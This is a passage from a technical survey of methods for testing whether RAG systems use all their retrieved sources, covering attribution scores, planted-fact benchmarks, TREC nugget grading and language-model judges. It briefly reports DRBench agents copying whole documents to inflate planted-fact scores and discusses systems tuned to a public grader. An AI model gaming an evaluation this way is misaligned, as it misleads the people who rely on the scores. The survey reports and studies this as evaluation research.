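Rerunning the generator works less well for long answers, because a model may word the same content differently each time. Context attribution methods get around this by keeping the original answer and asking the model how probable it is. The model works through the answer token by token, first with all the documents in the prompt and then with one missing. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the leave-one-out score of document *dᵢ* as

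$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,D)-\log p(R\mid Q,D\setminus\{d_i\})$$

where *R* is the answer, *Q* the question and *D* the set of documents. A high score means that the answer becomes much less likely without the document. If a complete leave answer says that Birch gives 12 weeks at 60% pay, removing Birch's policy should make that sentence far less probable. For the partial answer, the removal should change little. It might even make the answer more probable, since three sentences about Alder and Cedar are a more natural reply when the model has no information about Birch.

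Leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 calculations for *n* documents, so scoring every document in a long prompt can take far more computation than writing the answer. The method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which a commercial system may not provide.

Overlap is a bigger problem, as it is when testing questions. If two documents state the same fact, both look unused. Yuan and colleagues point out that duplicates are especially common among retrieved passages, because a retriever picks them all for relevance to the same question.

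Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common response. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapt them to retrieved documents. Let *v(S)* be how well the model can produce the original answer from a subset *S* of the documents. The Shapley value of a document is the amount it adds to *v*, averaged over every order in which someone could add the documents one by one:

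$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

A two-document case shows what this does and doesn't fix. For simplicity, let *v* be 1 if the documents are enough to produce the answer and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first document has the fact | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both have the same fact | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
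| The answer needs a fact from each | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The model already knows the answer | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Shapley values give credit to copies, but they give two copies the same credit as two documents that are both essential. For a comparison question, testers most need to tell these cases apart. Leave-one-out scores separate them, but can't distinguish copies from facts the model already knows. A tester who calculates both sets of scores can tell all four situations apart.

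Each copy of a fact also gets less credit as the number of copies grows. *v* goes from 0 to 1 only once, so five copies get 0.2 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this as an advantage, because it aims to value documents by what they add, and low values for duplicates encourage people to write something new. This is a drawback when testing whether a system read a source, because a low value doesn't mean that the system ignored the document.

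The exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of documents, which takes 1,024 calculations for ten documents and over a million for twenty, so researchers approximate it. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random groups of sources, records how the answer's probability changes, and fits a linear model whose weights are the scores. With 32 random removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out across its benchmarks. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) suggests ten calculations per document as a rule of thumb. It also notes that its method assumes independent documents, which is unrealistic for documents retrieved for the same question.

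Nematov and colleagues compared several of these approximations with exact Shapley values, using three small models and ten documents per question. They concluded that such methods are promising for RAG, but that it is still a significant challenge to handle documents that repeat, complete or depend on one another.

*MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model score how well each source supports each key point of the answer, then calculates Shapley values from those scores. This uses under 6% of the tokens that a brute-force calculation needs, and its choice of sources agreed closely with human annotations. But the method never removes anything from the generator's prompt, so it measures which documents could support the answer, much as matching does. It also credits each key point according to the best single source, so it probably gives little credit for a conclusion that needs three sources.

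The model's own knowledge also complicates this measurement, as it does when testing questions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to label each part of the prompt. The method sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and converts the rest to shares of the total. It labels a part as a real source if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of parts, and labels the others as mainly covered by the model's own knowledge.

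This rule can mislabel sources. If the three leave policies had shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, only the first would reach one third, even if the answer drew on all three. If every fact also appeared elsewhere in the prompt, all the scores could be near zero, and the rule might attribute the answer to the model's memory even though it came entirely from the documents.

Changing a fact is often more informative than removing a document. A tester could edit Birch's policy to give 14 weeks of leave instead of 12 and ask for the total again. If the answer goes from 48 to 50, the model used that figure. If two documents state Birch's leave and the tester edits only one, the number in the answer also suggests which one the model used. The answer may point out the conflict and give both figures, though, so the edited test isn't quite the same task as the original.

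### Planted facts

Tracing is easier if the designer decides in advance which documents contain which facts. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Summary of a Haystack* with a test called SummHay. A language model invented specific facts, called insights, under several subtopics, then wrote about 100 conversations or news articles, each containing a chosen set of insights. Every insight appears in at least five documents. The system being tested must summarise one subtopic in bullet points and cite all the documents that contain each insight.

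SummHay scores coverage and citations separately. One of the paper's examples is a summary about coping with exam stress, which should contain three insights. The summary states the first fully (100 points), the second partly (50) and the third not at all (0), so its coverage is 50. For citations, the score is the F1 between the documents that the summary cites for an insight and the ones that contain it:

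- The first insight is in five documents. The summary cites two, and one of them is right, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 0.29.
- The second is in six documents. The summary cites five, and four of them are right, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73.

A joint score multiplies coverage by citation F1 for each insight and averages the results, which here gives (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0)/3 = 21.8.

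The models of 2024 found most of the insights but cited few of their sources. Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage and 22.3 for citations with all the documents in its prompt, and 81.4 and 50.7 with only the most relevant ones, selected by the researchers. Two people who also worked from the relevant documents scored 74.5 for coverage and 73.9 for citations, but these figures are rough because they wrote only ten summaries. The results are too old to be much of a guide to current systems. They still show why a test should score coverage and citations separately, since coverage alone would have ranked Claude 3 Opus above the people.

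High coverage doesn't mean that a system used every document, because the insights repeat. In the exam-stress example, 12 documents contain at least one of the three insights, but two documents are enough to find all three. A system could ignore the other ten and still get full marks for coverage. Only its citation recall would fall, and a system that read all 12 but cited two would get the same recall score. SummHay therefore tests whether a system reports all the sources of a fact, not whether it needs all of them to answer. To make every document necessary, a designer would plant each fact in only one document.

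Laban and colleagues also used SummHay to test whether a document's position matters. GPT-4o's joint score was 24.1 with the relevant documents at the end of the prompt, compared with 11.4 in random order. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the relevant documents at the start, scoring 47.1 compared with 37.9 in random order. The facts and documents were the same in each case, so the difference is due to position alone.

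Tests based on planted facts need a limit on answer length. *DRBench* applies the method to business research reports, and in early trials several agents found nearly 100% of the planted facts by copying out whole documents. The benchmark therefore caps the number of findings in a report at slightly more than the number of planted facts. The drawback is that an agent gets little credit for useful findings that weren't planted. SummHay gives the system more information about the expected answer by specifying exactly how many bullet points to write.

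The main limitation is that these tests work only on documents that the designers control. Laban and colleagues wrote each document independently, with no references between them. They think this makes the task easier than a real one. A system that uses every planted document may still skip sources in a real collection.

### The same policy under each method

The methods can give different results for the same answer. The table shows whether each would count Birch's policy as a source, assuming the retriever found it.

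| What happened | Matching facts | Citations | Removing the policy | Planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer leaves Birch out | No | No | No | No |
| It states Birch's terms without a citation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| It states them from memory and cites the policy | Yes | Yes | No | Can't happen if the facts are invented |
| The policy and a magazine table both state them | Yes, and the table too | Whichever it cites | No | Yes, and the table too |
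| It says only that Alder pays the most | No | Only if it cites the policy | Perhaps not | No |

In the last row, removing Birch's policy might change little because Alder wins without it too.

For ordinary documents, the most useful sign is a disagreement between matching and removal. If an answer still states Birch's terms after Birch's policy is removed, either the model already knew the terms or another document in the prompt contains them. Hiding every copy that matching finds, as Yuan and colleagues did, helps show which.

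## Grading long answers for coverage

Nugget grading measures how much of the needed content an answer contains. Tracing the answer to its documents doesn't show this, though it does show which sources the answer drew on. NIST's assessors first did nugget grading in 2003, and language models can now do part of the work.

### From assessors to AutoNuggetizer

In the 2003 version, which Voorhees describes, one assessor wrote the nuggets from relevant documents and then marked which of them each system's answer contained. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, kept this procedure but gave both halves to GPT-4o. Their software, AutoNuggetizer, works in four steps:

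1. The model reads documents that are at least loosely related to the question, ten at a time, and keeps a running list of facts of at most 12 words each. With each batch it adds facts, merges repeats and keeps the list to 30 or fewer.
2. A second prompt has the model mark each nugget as vital or okay. The software puts the vital ones first and keeps the top 20.
3. The model reads an answer alongside the nuggets and gives each nugget one of three labels: full, partial or no support. "Support" here means that the answer states the fact, not that a citation backs it.
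4. The software calculates the scores.

The main score is strict vital recall. A looser version gives half credit for partial support:

$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets with full support}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}\qquad V=\frac{\text{full}+0.5\times\text{partial}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues had several models draft nuggets separately, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts.

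To check the automatic version, NIST's assessors also did the job mostly by hand. They received 30 machine-written nuggets with no importance labels, then spent about an hour per question adding, removing and combining nuggets while consulting the documents. The same assessor then labelled each answer without seeing the model's labels.

The two procedures can disagree sharply about the same answer. GPT-4o wrote a sample answer to a 2024 question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Under the automatic procedure, the answer fully stated four of nine vital nuggets, for a strict vital recall of 0.44. It stated only one of the six vital nuggets on the assessor's list, for a score of 0.17.

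Part of the gap comes from the model and the assessor reading the answer differently. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentions transport to the coast but no forts, and the model graded this nugget as fully supported while the assessor graded it as unsupported. The model was stricter about the exchange of slaves for firearms, which it graded as only partially supported, while the assessor graded almost the same nugget as fully supported.

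The lists also differed. Working from the documents that assessors had judged relevant, the model marked 11 facts as vital. The assessor chose six, three of which the model had rated only "okay". Strict vital recall therefore depends heavily on which facts the grader considers vital, and careful graders can disagree about that.

### Grading the leave answer

If all seven nuggets of the parental leave question are vital, the partial-source answer that leaves out Birch has a strict vital recall of 4/7, or 0.57. A grader would probably label the seventh nugget, that Alder pays the most, as partly supported, because the answer ranks only two of the three firms. With half credit for that nugget, the score is 4.5/7, or 0.64.

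A second answer gives the length of leave at all three firms but the pay only at Alder. Like the first, it states four of the seven nuggets. The table groups the nuggets by the documents they come from.

| Source of the nuggets | Nuggets | Answer without Birch | Answer without most pay terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Birch's policy | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cedar's policy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
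| All three policies (the conclusion) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict total | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Both answers score 0.57, although one omits Birch and the other uses all three sources. With half credit, the answer that omits Birch scores higher. The omission is visible only in the row for Birch's policy, which scores 0 out of 2. AutoNuggetizer does not group nuggets by source, and TREC's published scores do not include this breakdown, but a tester who knows where each nugget came from can easily calculate it.

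The designer of a constructed question set already knows which documents state which nuggets. In an open collection, a language model usually has to work this out, and it makes mistakes. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* reports that model-generated links between documents and nuggets had about 69% precision and 90% recall against human assessment on the 2024 TREC questions. At that precision, roughly three in ten links assign a nugget to a document that doesn't contain it.

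### Scores at TREC 2025

In 2025, TREC assessors graded by hand 20 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers) on 22 of the track's 105 narratives. Strict vital recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, so even the best run left out or only partly stated about three-fifths of the vital facts.

The track also reports sub-narrative coverage, the share of a narrative's headings that an answer covers. These scores were much higher, from 0.16 to 0.70, because a heading counts as covered as soon as the answer fully states one nugget under it. Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with five nuggets for the narrative about sport and society:

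| Nugget | Importance | Heading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay is unequal and controversial | Vital | Pay | Full |
| Events such as the Olympics foster national pride | Vital | Culture | Partial |
| Business interests shape pay and media rights | Vital | Business | Partial |
| Sport fosters social cohesion | Okay | Society | Full |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting and sponsors | Okay | Business | None |

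For these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 1/3, since only the first vital nugget has full support. Sub-narrative coverage is 2/4, because the answer covers pay and society but not culture or business. One of the two covered sub-narratives counts only because of an okay nugget.

This measure suits a reader who wants an overview, but it is a poor test of whether an answer used every source. If the headings for the leave question were "length" and "pay", an answer that described only Alder's policy would cover both. The measure would detect the omission only if the headings named the firms.

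Good citation support did not guarantee good coverage. In 2025, the run with the best human scores for citation support (0.84 weighted precision) also had the lowest strict vital recall (0.06).

The best score in 2026 was much higher, at 0.729, but the scores aren't directly comparable because answers could run to 1,024 words instead of 400, and the collection, requests and nuggets were all different.

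### People and language models as graders

Upadhyay and colleagues graded the 2025 runs in four ways, each time replacing one more human step with a model. The table shows the results for Kun-Third, the run with the highest strict vital recall under human grading.

| Relevance of documents | Nuggets | Labels for answers | Strict vital recall | Sub-narrative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Model, edited by people | People | 0.39 | 0.70 |
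| People | Model, edited by people | Model | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| People | Model | Model | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Model | Model | Model | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The first two rows use the same nuggets and the same answers, so the rise from 0.39 to 0.48 is entirely due to whether a person or a language model graded the answers. The model scored all 20 runs higher than people did, by 0.03 to 0.16, and the average rose from 0.25 to 0.34. A company that grades its own system with a language model could easily believe that the system states a third of the vital facts when a person would find a quarter.

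Across all the runs, the fully automatic method agreed least with people on strict vital recall, even though its score of 0.43 is closer to the human score than the two in between. Agreement was better when people judged which documents were relevant, and best when the model only labelled the answers. Deciding which facts belong on the list therefore seems to cause more disagreement than checking whether an answer states them.

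One reason may be that models and assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant, and the nuggets come from those documents. On TREC's scale from 0 to 4, the best automatic judge gave the same grade as the assessors only 34% of the time. But this counts a 2 against a 3 as a miss, and many such misses wouldn't change which documents the nuggets come from.

If a model is equally lenient with everyone, it can still rank systems correctly. Researchers usually measure this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

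$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. For the 2024 track, Pradeep and colleagues compared the fully automatic scores with the mostly manual ones for 45 runs on 21 questions. The ranking of runs by average score had a τ of 0.783, so the two methods put about 89% of pairs of runs in the same order. When they ranked the runs on each question separately and averaged the results, τ fell to 0.518, or about 76% of pairs. When they treated every answer to every question as a separate observation, τ was 0.324.

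Upadhyay and colleagues describe the same pattern for 2025, with high agreement on whole runs and much more scatter on single narratives. Averaging over many questions cancels some of a model's errors, so an automatic grader is a reasonable tool for choosing between two systems. It is much less reliable for judging a single answer, for example deciding whether one report left out Birch.

Automatic scores can also be too low. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* reports that, on the same batch of 25 narratives, human assessors found 46.1% of the vital nuggets in DM-Lab's answers and the automatic assessment found 7.7%. The gap, whose cause is unclear, is far larger than any in the 2025 table and in the opposite direction, so testers can't correct a model's scores by subtracting a fixed amount for leniency.

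### Nuggets that need a citation

AutoNuggetizer gives credit for a fact whether or not the answer cites a source for it. In the RAGTIME track, a report covers a question-and-answer nugget only if a sentence in the report gives an accepted answer and the documents cited in that sentence support it. The track also scores *sentence support*, the share of sentences that their citations support, and combines it with nugget coverage into an F1 score.

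Coverage was low by this standard. Lawrie and colleagues report that the best run covered only about 23% of the nuggets, although the assessors found at least one nugget in 9,485 of the 24,399 sentences. Because of an error in assigning the work, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 sentence-citation pairs, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. This probably didn't distort the ranking much, because the order of the runs on coverage barely changed when the organisers assumed that none of the citations left to GPT-5 Mini were supported.

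Auto-ARGUE, an automatic version of this procedure, uses the assessors' nuggets, but a Llama model does the matching and checks the citations. Its scores were about twice as high as those from people. For example, it gave the organisers' own run 0.50 for coverage, while people gave it 0.23. The automatic and human rankings had a τ of 0.549 for coverage, 0.663 for sentence support and 0.622 for F1.

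Under the track's rules, any one accepted answer earns full credit for its question. If an assessor wrote "How long is the leave?" and listed all three firms' terms as accepted answers, a report that mentioned only Alder's 16 weeks would get full credit for that question. To catch a missing source, the assessor has to write a separate question for each firm.

Second, every document that a sentence cites must support the whole sentence on its own. The conclusion that Alder pays the most needs all three policies, and none of them supports it alone. A complete answer that cites all three would get no credit for the conclusion, so it could score at most 6/7, the same as an answer that only listed the six separate facts. The rule makes sense for single facts, because it stops a system from adding irrelevant citations, but it penalises sentences that compare documents.

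Agreement with an official ranking doesn't prove that a grader measures coverage. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, built a judge that compares pairs of reports, has a model write up to 20 questions that the better reports answer well, and grades every report from 0 to 5 on each question. One of the three scores they computed from these grades, the share of questions graded 4 or 5, measures coverage and had a τ of 0.36 with the official ranking. Another, the single highest grade, ignores everything a report leaves out but had a slightly higher τ of 0.39. Auto-ARGUE's F1 reached 0.64, and a judge based only on length reached 0.22.

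### Grading from the question alone

All these methods need someone to prepare a list of facts for each question. Choi, Yun and colleagues avoid this step. Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, present Q-CARE, which uses only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. A language model

- splits the question into sub-questions, unless it has a single focus,
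- splits the answer into separate claims,
- finds the claims that are relevant to each sub-question, and
- decides whether those claims are enough to answer it.

*Completeness* is the share of sub-questions that the answer fully addresses. Q-CARE also scores the share of claims that help answer a sub-question and the share that the retrieved passages support.

This should work well for the question that names Alder, Birch and Cedar, because the sub-questions about Birch would go unanswered. It would probably fail on "Which firms in the collection give at least 15 weeks?" That question has one focus, so Q-CARE would not split it. A judge with no list of firms would find an answer that named only Alder sufficient, although Cedar also qualifies. Q-CARE can find omissions that are clear from the question's wording, while nuggets can also cover facts found only in the documents.

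Choi and colleagues tested Q-CARE on 320 questions, with answers from eight models. Its completeness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52 on questions with definite answers and 0.47 on open-ended ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.28 for the best of four existing methods. This comparison favours Q-CARE because the human raters followed its steps, using sub-questions and claims that GPT-5 had written.

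An outside set of conversations with existing human ratings is a fairer test. In this test, the better of two versions of Q-CARE beat the older measures of completeness on three of four collections, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.68. The results also depend on the grading model. Replacing the default with a small Llama model lowered the correlation on open-ended questions from 0.47 to 0.11.

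### Topic lists and head-to-head judging

ASTRA-QA falls between these approaches because its prepared lists contain short topics instead of full facts. A model, GPT-5.1 in the experiments, extracts topics from the answer and matches them with the list. Recall is the share of listed topics that the answer covers, and precision is the share of the answer's topics that are on the list.

Precision in this sense can fall even when everything in the answer is correct. If an answer about leave adds Cedar's notice period, which is true but not on the list, its precision drops. This discourages padding, but a low F1 might then come from extra material and not from an omission, so a tester looking for missing sources should use recall. The model that extracts the topics also sees the reference list, which could bias it toward finding the listed topics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores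 depend on the quality of the lists and the extraction, and that they don't fully capture how well an answer is organised.

Many researchers instead show a judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. With 11 configurations, as in the ASTRA-QA experiments, this takes 55 comparisons per question, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues recommend using both orders because win rates can change noticeably when the answers swap places. On a sample of 200 questions, head-to-head judging took about 43 hours and topic scoring took about 2 hours. The two approaches gave the same ranking for the five methods shown in detail.

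The main problem with head-to-head judging of answers that use only some of the sources is that a win shows which answer is better, but not what either one lacks. This matters more than the cost of judging. For example, if both answers omit Birch, one still wins and the result doesn't show the omission.

Results also depend on which model is the judge. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* compares the team's system with the organisers' baseline on the same 20 topics, using three models from the GPT-5.6 family as judges. The team's system won 17.5%, 25% or 45% of the comparisons, depending on the judge. The judges' preferences also correlated with answer length, and the judges missed citation weaknesses that a separate check found.

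Human preferences varied too. In the first batch of the 2026 evaluation, assessors judged answers as a whole and preferred the team's run built on GLM-5, an open-weight model, even though it scored lower on automated coverage. In the second batch, assessors used nuggets as a guide and preferred a run built on a GPT-5.6 model. The different instructions may not fully explain the change, because the two batches also had different narratives. Still, readers who judge the overall impression may reasonably choose a different answer from readers who check for particular facts, and only the second group is looking for a missing source.

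### Facts that the answer key leaves out

A nugget list can only include facts that someone found. At TREC, the nuggets come from documents that assessors or models have judged, most of which the competing systems retrieved. If no system had retrieved Birch's policy, the list would contain only facts about Alder and Cedar. The partial-source answer would then include every nugget and get full marks.

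The usual defence against an incomplete answer key is to pool documents from many systems. RAGTIME, which had 13 participating teams, pooled the top three documents from each retrieval run and up to three cited documents for each sentence of every report. Runs from the same team tended to cite similar documents, so the number of teams probably matters more than the number of runs. Pooling doesn't help a company that writes nuggets from its own retriever's results, because the key will also lack whatever the retriever missed. It is safer to build the question from known documents, so that the list of required sources exists before any system searches.

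Another objection is that an answer limited to 400 words could not include everything. Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers tend to score higher, although scores also varied widely among answers of the same length. In RAGTIME, the highest coverage score from Auto-ARGUE was 0.50 for reports of up to 2,000 characters and 0.64 for reports of up to 10,000.

For the 2024 TREC questions, however, the word limit can't explain much of the shortfall. AutoNuggetizer keeps at most 20 nuggets of at most 12 words each, so together they come to no more than 240 words. But a system doesn't know which facts the graders will choose, so it also uses words on others. In DM-Lab's development tests, a version of its system that used the answer key's nuggets had a strict vital score of only 0.481, compared with 0.363 for the ordinary version. A score of 1 may therefore be unrealistic, and a system's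 score is more informative when compared with that of a strong reference system.

A length limit can also remove a source that the system used. Most RAGTIME runs went over the limit, and the organisers cut the reports to length before grading. If a report left Birch to the end, this cut could remove it.

The third gap is that the nugget list can miss conclusions. AutoNuggetizer takes its facts from documents, and no document in the leave example shows which of the three firms pays the most. A model given the policies in one batch could work this out, but it is prompted only for the information needed to answer the question, in short phrases. Human assessors can add the conclusion when they edit the list, but it is then one nugget in seven, so an answer that lists all six terms and never compares them scores 6/7, or 86%. A designer who cares about the comparison should report that nugget separately,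 or ask for something that can't be right without it, such as the total.

### Systems built around the grader

Because the grading methods are public, a team can build a system around them. Dietz, Li and colleagues did this openly to see how much it would help. *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025* describes their system, Crucible, which first writes its own question-and-answer nuggets from retrieved documents. It then looks for a sentence that answers each question and builds the report from those sentences. Most versions also drop any citation that fails a check using exactly the same prompt as Auto-ARGUE.

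Lawrie and colleagues report results for two Crucible runs that differed only in this citation check. With the check, sentence support rose from 0.83 to 0.95 when graded by Auto-ARGUE and from 0.49 to 0.54 when graded by human assessors. The check did improve the citations, but the gain was more than twice as large under automatic grading as under human grading.

Coverage was harder to influence. Dietz and colleagues report that Crucible's scores from Auto-ARGUE ranged from 0.27 to 0.35, around the median of 0.33. Crucible had access to the grader's method of checking for nuggets, but not to the nuggets the assessors had written. Also keeping only sentences that matched Crucible's own nuggets didn't help, because those weren't the assessors' nuggets.

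A system can try to guess the assessors' list, though. Dietz and Yang later had a model write 20 questions for each report request without looking at any documents. Reports built from these questions had a coverage of 0.447, slightly better than the 0.425 from questions that their judge had derived by comparing reports. The best run from any team reached 0.470. What assessors want in a report therefore appears fairly predictable.

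Anticipating what a reader needs to know is part of writing a good report, so it isn't necessarily cheating, and RAGTIME planned a task for 2026 that scores systems on it. It becomes a problem when a system scores higher because its team knows the test, not because its answer is better. *Insider Knowledge* (2026), which also uses Crucible, identifies three ways this can happen: a team can tune its system to what the grader measures and neglect everything else, adjust its output using knowledge of the grader's prompt and model, or predict the nuggets. The paper concludes that Auto-ARGUE is robust only if key parts of the evaluation stay secret.

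When grading answers that use only some of the sources, the greatest risk is that the system and the grader take their nuggets from the same search results and so miss the same information. Dietz and Yang recommend that organisers keep people involved, use several independent measures and avoid relying on a single machine-written list of nuggets.

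## Experiments that separate retrieval from the use of what was retrieved

A low coverage score for an answer that omits Birch's leave policy doesn't show whether the retriever failed to return the policy or the generator didn't use it. To find out, a tester can change one component, keep the other the same and grade the new answer.

### Changing one component at a time

Two ratios describe what happened to the six single-source facts in the leave question (the length and pay terms at each firm). Retrieval coverage is the share of needed facts that appear somewhere in the retrieved passages. Transfer rate is the share of those retrieved facts that reach the answer. If the generator adds no needed facts from memory, then

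$$\text{answer coverage}=\text{retrieval coverage}\times\text{transfer rate}$$

The partial answer states four of the six facts, and it could come from either of these runs:

| Policies retrieved | Retrieval coverage | Transfer rate | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 6/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Alder and Cedar | 4/6 | 4/4 | 4/6 |

The two runs produce identical answers but need different fixes. In the first, a better generator could raise answer coverage to 6/6, but a better retriever would not help. In the second, the generator already used everything it received, so only a better retriever would help.

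Testing each component alone can mislead if both are at fault. Suppose the retriever misses Birch's policy and the generator tends to stop after describing two firms. Adding the policy alone doesn't fix the answer, and neither does replacing the generator alone. A tester who tried only those two changes might decide that neither component was to blame. Making both changes at once would reveal the problem, so a full test needs all four combinations of original and changed components.

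Testers usually simulate a perfect retriever with an *oracle context*, giving the generator the documents known to contain the answer. *MoNaCo* tested two generators with no documents, with the top 20 results of a keyword search, and with all the evidence. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Generator | No documents | Keyword search | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 37.3 | 58.7 |
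| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.7 | 35.1 | 58.8 |

Replacing the search results with the full evidence raised scores by 21 to 24 points. Swapping one generator for the other changed scores by about two points at most. The two models were of similar strength, so this small difference may not hold for other generators.

The last column also shows the errors that would remain with a perfect retriever. With all the evidence in its prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 67% and a coverage of 56%. The questions are hard even then, since 38% of them require an operation such as finding a maximum or an average. Newer models may well do better.

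An oracle context adds the missing evidence, but it also removes the irrelevant passages. Both models scored lower with the keyword results than with no documents, even though the prompt told them to ignore anything irrelevant. Some of the gain from the oracle context may therefore come from removing the irrelevant passages. Testers can separate the two effects by mixing the right documents with irrelevant ones.

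### Finding one fact or finding them all

Banerjee and colleagues used MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news, to separate retrieval from the use of what was retrieved. Their retriever's top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

A gap of this kind is what simple probability predicts. If a retriever finds each of *n* facts independently with probability *p*, then

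$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n\qquad P(\text{all})=p^n$$

If *p* is 0.5 and there are three facts, the retriever finds at least one fact 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. To find all three 90% of the time, it must find each one about 96.5% of the time. A retriever that usually finds something relevant can therefore be very poor at finding every source a comparison needs.

To see how this affects answers, Banerjee and colleagues gave three generators longer and longer lists of passages for 50 of the questions. They also gave them an oracle condition, with all the source articles shuffled together with 20 irrelevant ones. The generators had to cite the lines they relied on. The last three columns show how often their answers were correct.

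| What the generator received | Questions with all facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 passages | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| Top 50 passages | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| Top 200 passages | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| All source articles and 20 others | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

Replacing the 10 passages with the full articles raised accuracy by 26 to 34 points, so missing evidence clearly caused many errors. But GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly when only 28% came with all their facts (first row), so it must have answered at least 32% correctly without complete evidence. This fits the earlier finding that models can get many MultiHop-RAG answers right without seeing the sources together, and it means that accuracy on this set understates how often a source is missing.

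With 50 questions, each one is worth two points, so small differences between cells mean little. The top and bottom rows also differ in more than retrieval quality, because the retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the oracle condition supplied the right ones in a much smaller set. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, the gap therefore combines errors in finding the right articles, errors in finding the right passages in them, and any difference in how well the models read passages and whole articles.

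A larger run with 200 questions and three open-weight models shows how much the generator matters. When the list grew from 10 passages to 200, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 74%. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model, stayed at 28.5%, even though retrieval had improved equally for both.

To compare full papers with retrieved paragraphs from the same documents, the researchers adapted QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. They put each paper among ten others and rewrote the question to identify the paper by an author's name or a few words from its title. In one condition the generator received all 11 papers, and in the other it received the three paragraphs from them that a retriever ranked highest. On the 38 answerable questions, all five generators scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the full papers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

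The overall averages hid most of this difference. With only three paragraphs, the models refused to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the papers. The other 12 questions in the sample had no answer, so refusing them was correct and offset many of the wrong refusals. A tester who mixes answerable and unanswerable questions should score them separately. Each of these questions concerns only one paper, however, so the test measures whether a system finds the right document, not whether it finds several.

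The paper's cleanest experiment changed only the retriever's index. Many paragraphs never mention the title or authors of the paper they come from, which makes them hard to match with a question that does. Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before turning them into vectors, but did not change the format of the text shown to the generator. When the retriever searched all of the roughly 280 papers, the share of the 200 questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61%. On the answerable questions, the four stronger generators improved by 0.10 to 0.13 and Nemotron by 0.03.

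All five still scored 0.04 to 0.15 lower than they did with the 11 full papers, so the paper's title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, is too strong. Better retrieval closed roughly half of the gap, and the rest may come from losing the text around each paragraph, which can define its terms or explain its method.

### When extra facts don't reach the answer

The MultiHop-RAG answers are only a word or a short phrase. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel ran a similar swap with long answers in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*. They used 56 questions from the 2024 TREC RAG track and kept almost everything fixed. The generator was always Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and it always received ten passages, cut to 250 words each and chosen from the same 100 candidates. Its instructions asked for about twelve sentences. Only the method of choosing the ten passages changed:

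- The separate selector scored each passage on its own and took the top ten.
- The estimated selector had GPT-4o split the question into ten sub-questions, used a second model to predict which passages answered which, and kept adding the passage that answered the most sub-questions still uncovered.
- The perfect selector worked in the same way, but used the reference nuggets and the reference list of which passages contain them.

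| Measure | Separate | Estimated | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval coverage | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| Transfer rate | 0.294 | 0.326 | 0.275 |
| Answer coverage | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.247 |
| Strict vital recall | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Cited sentences with support | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.642 |

The perfect selector retrieved clearly more of the needed facts than the estimated one, but the answers were slightly worse on all four other measures. None of those four differences was significant after correcting for testing five measures at once. The extra facts therefore brought no visible benefit, but this isn't good evidence that they did harm.

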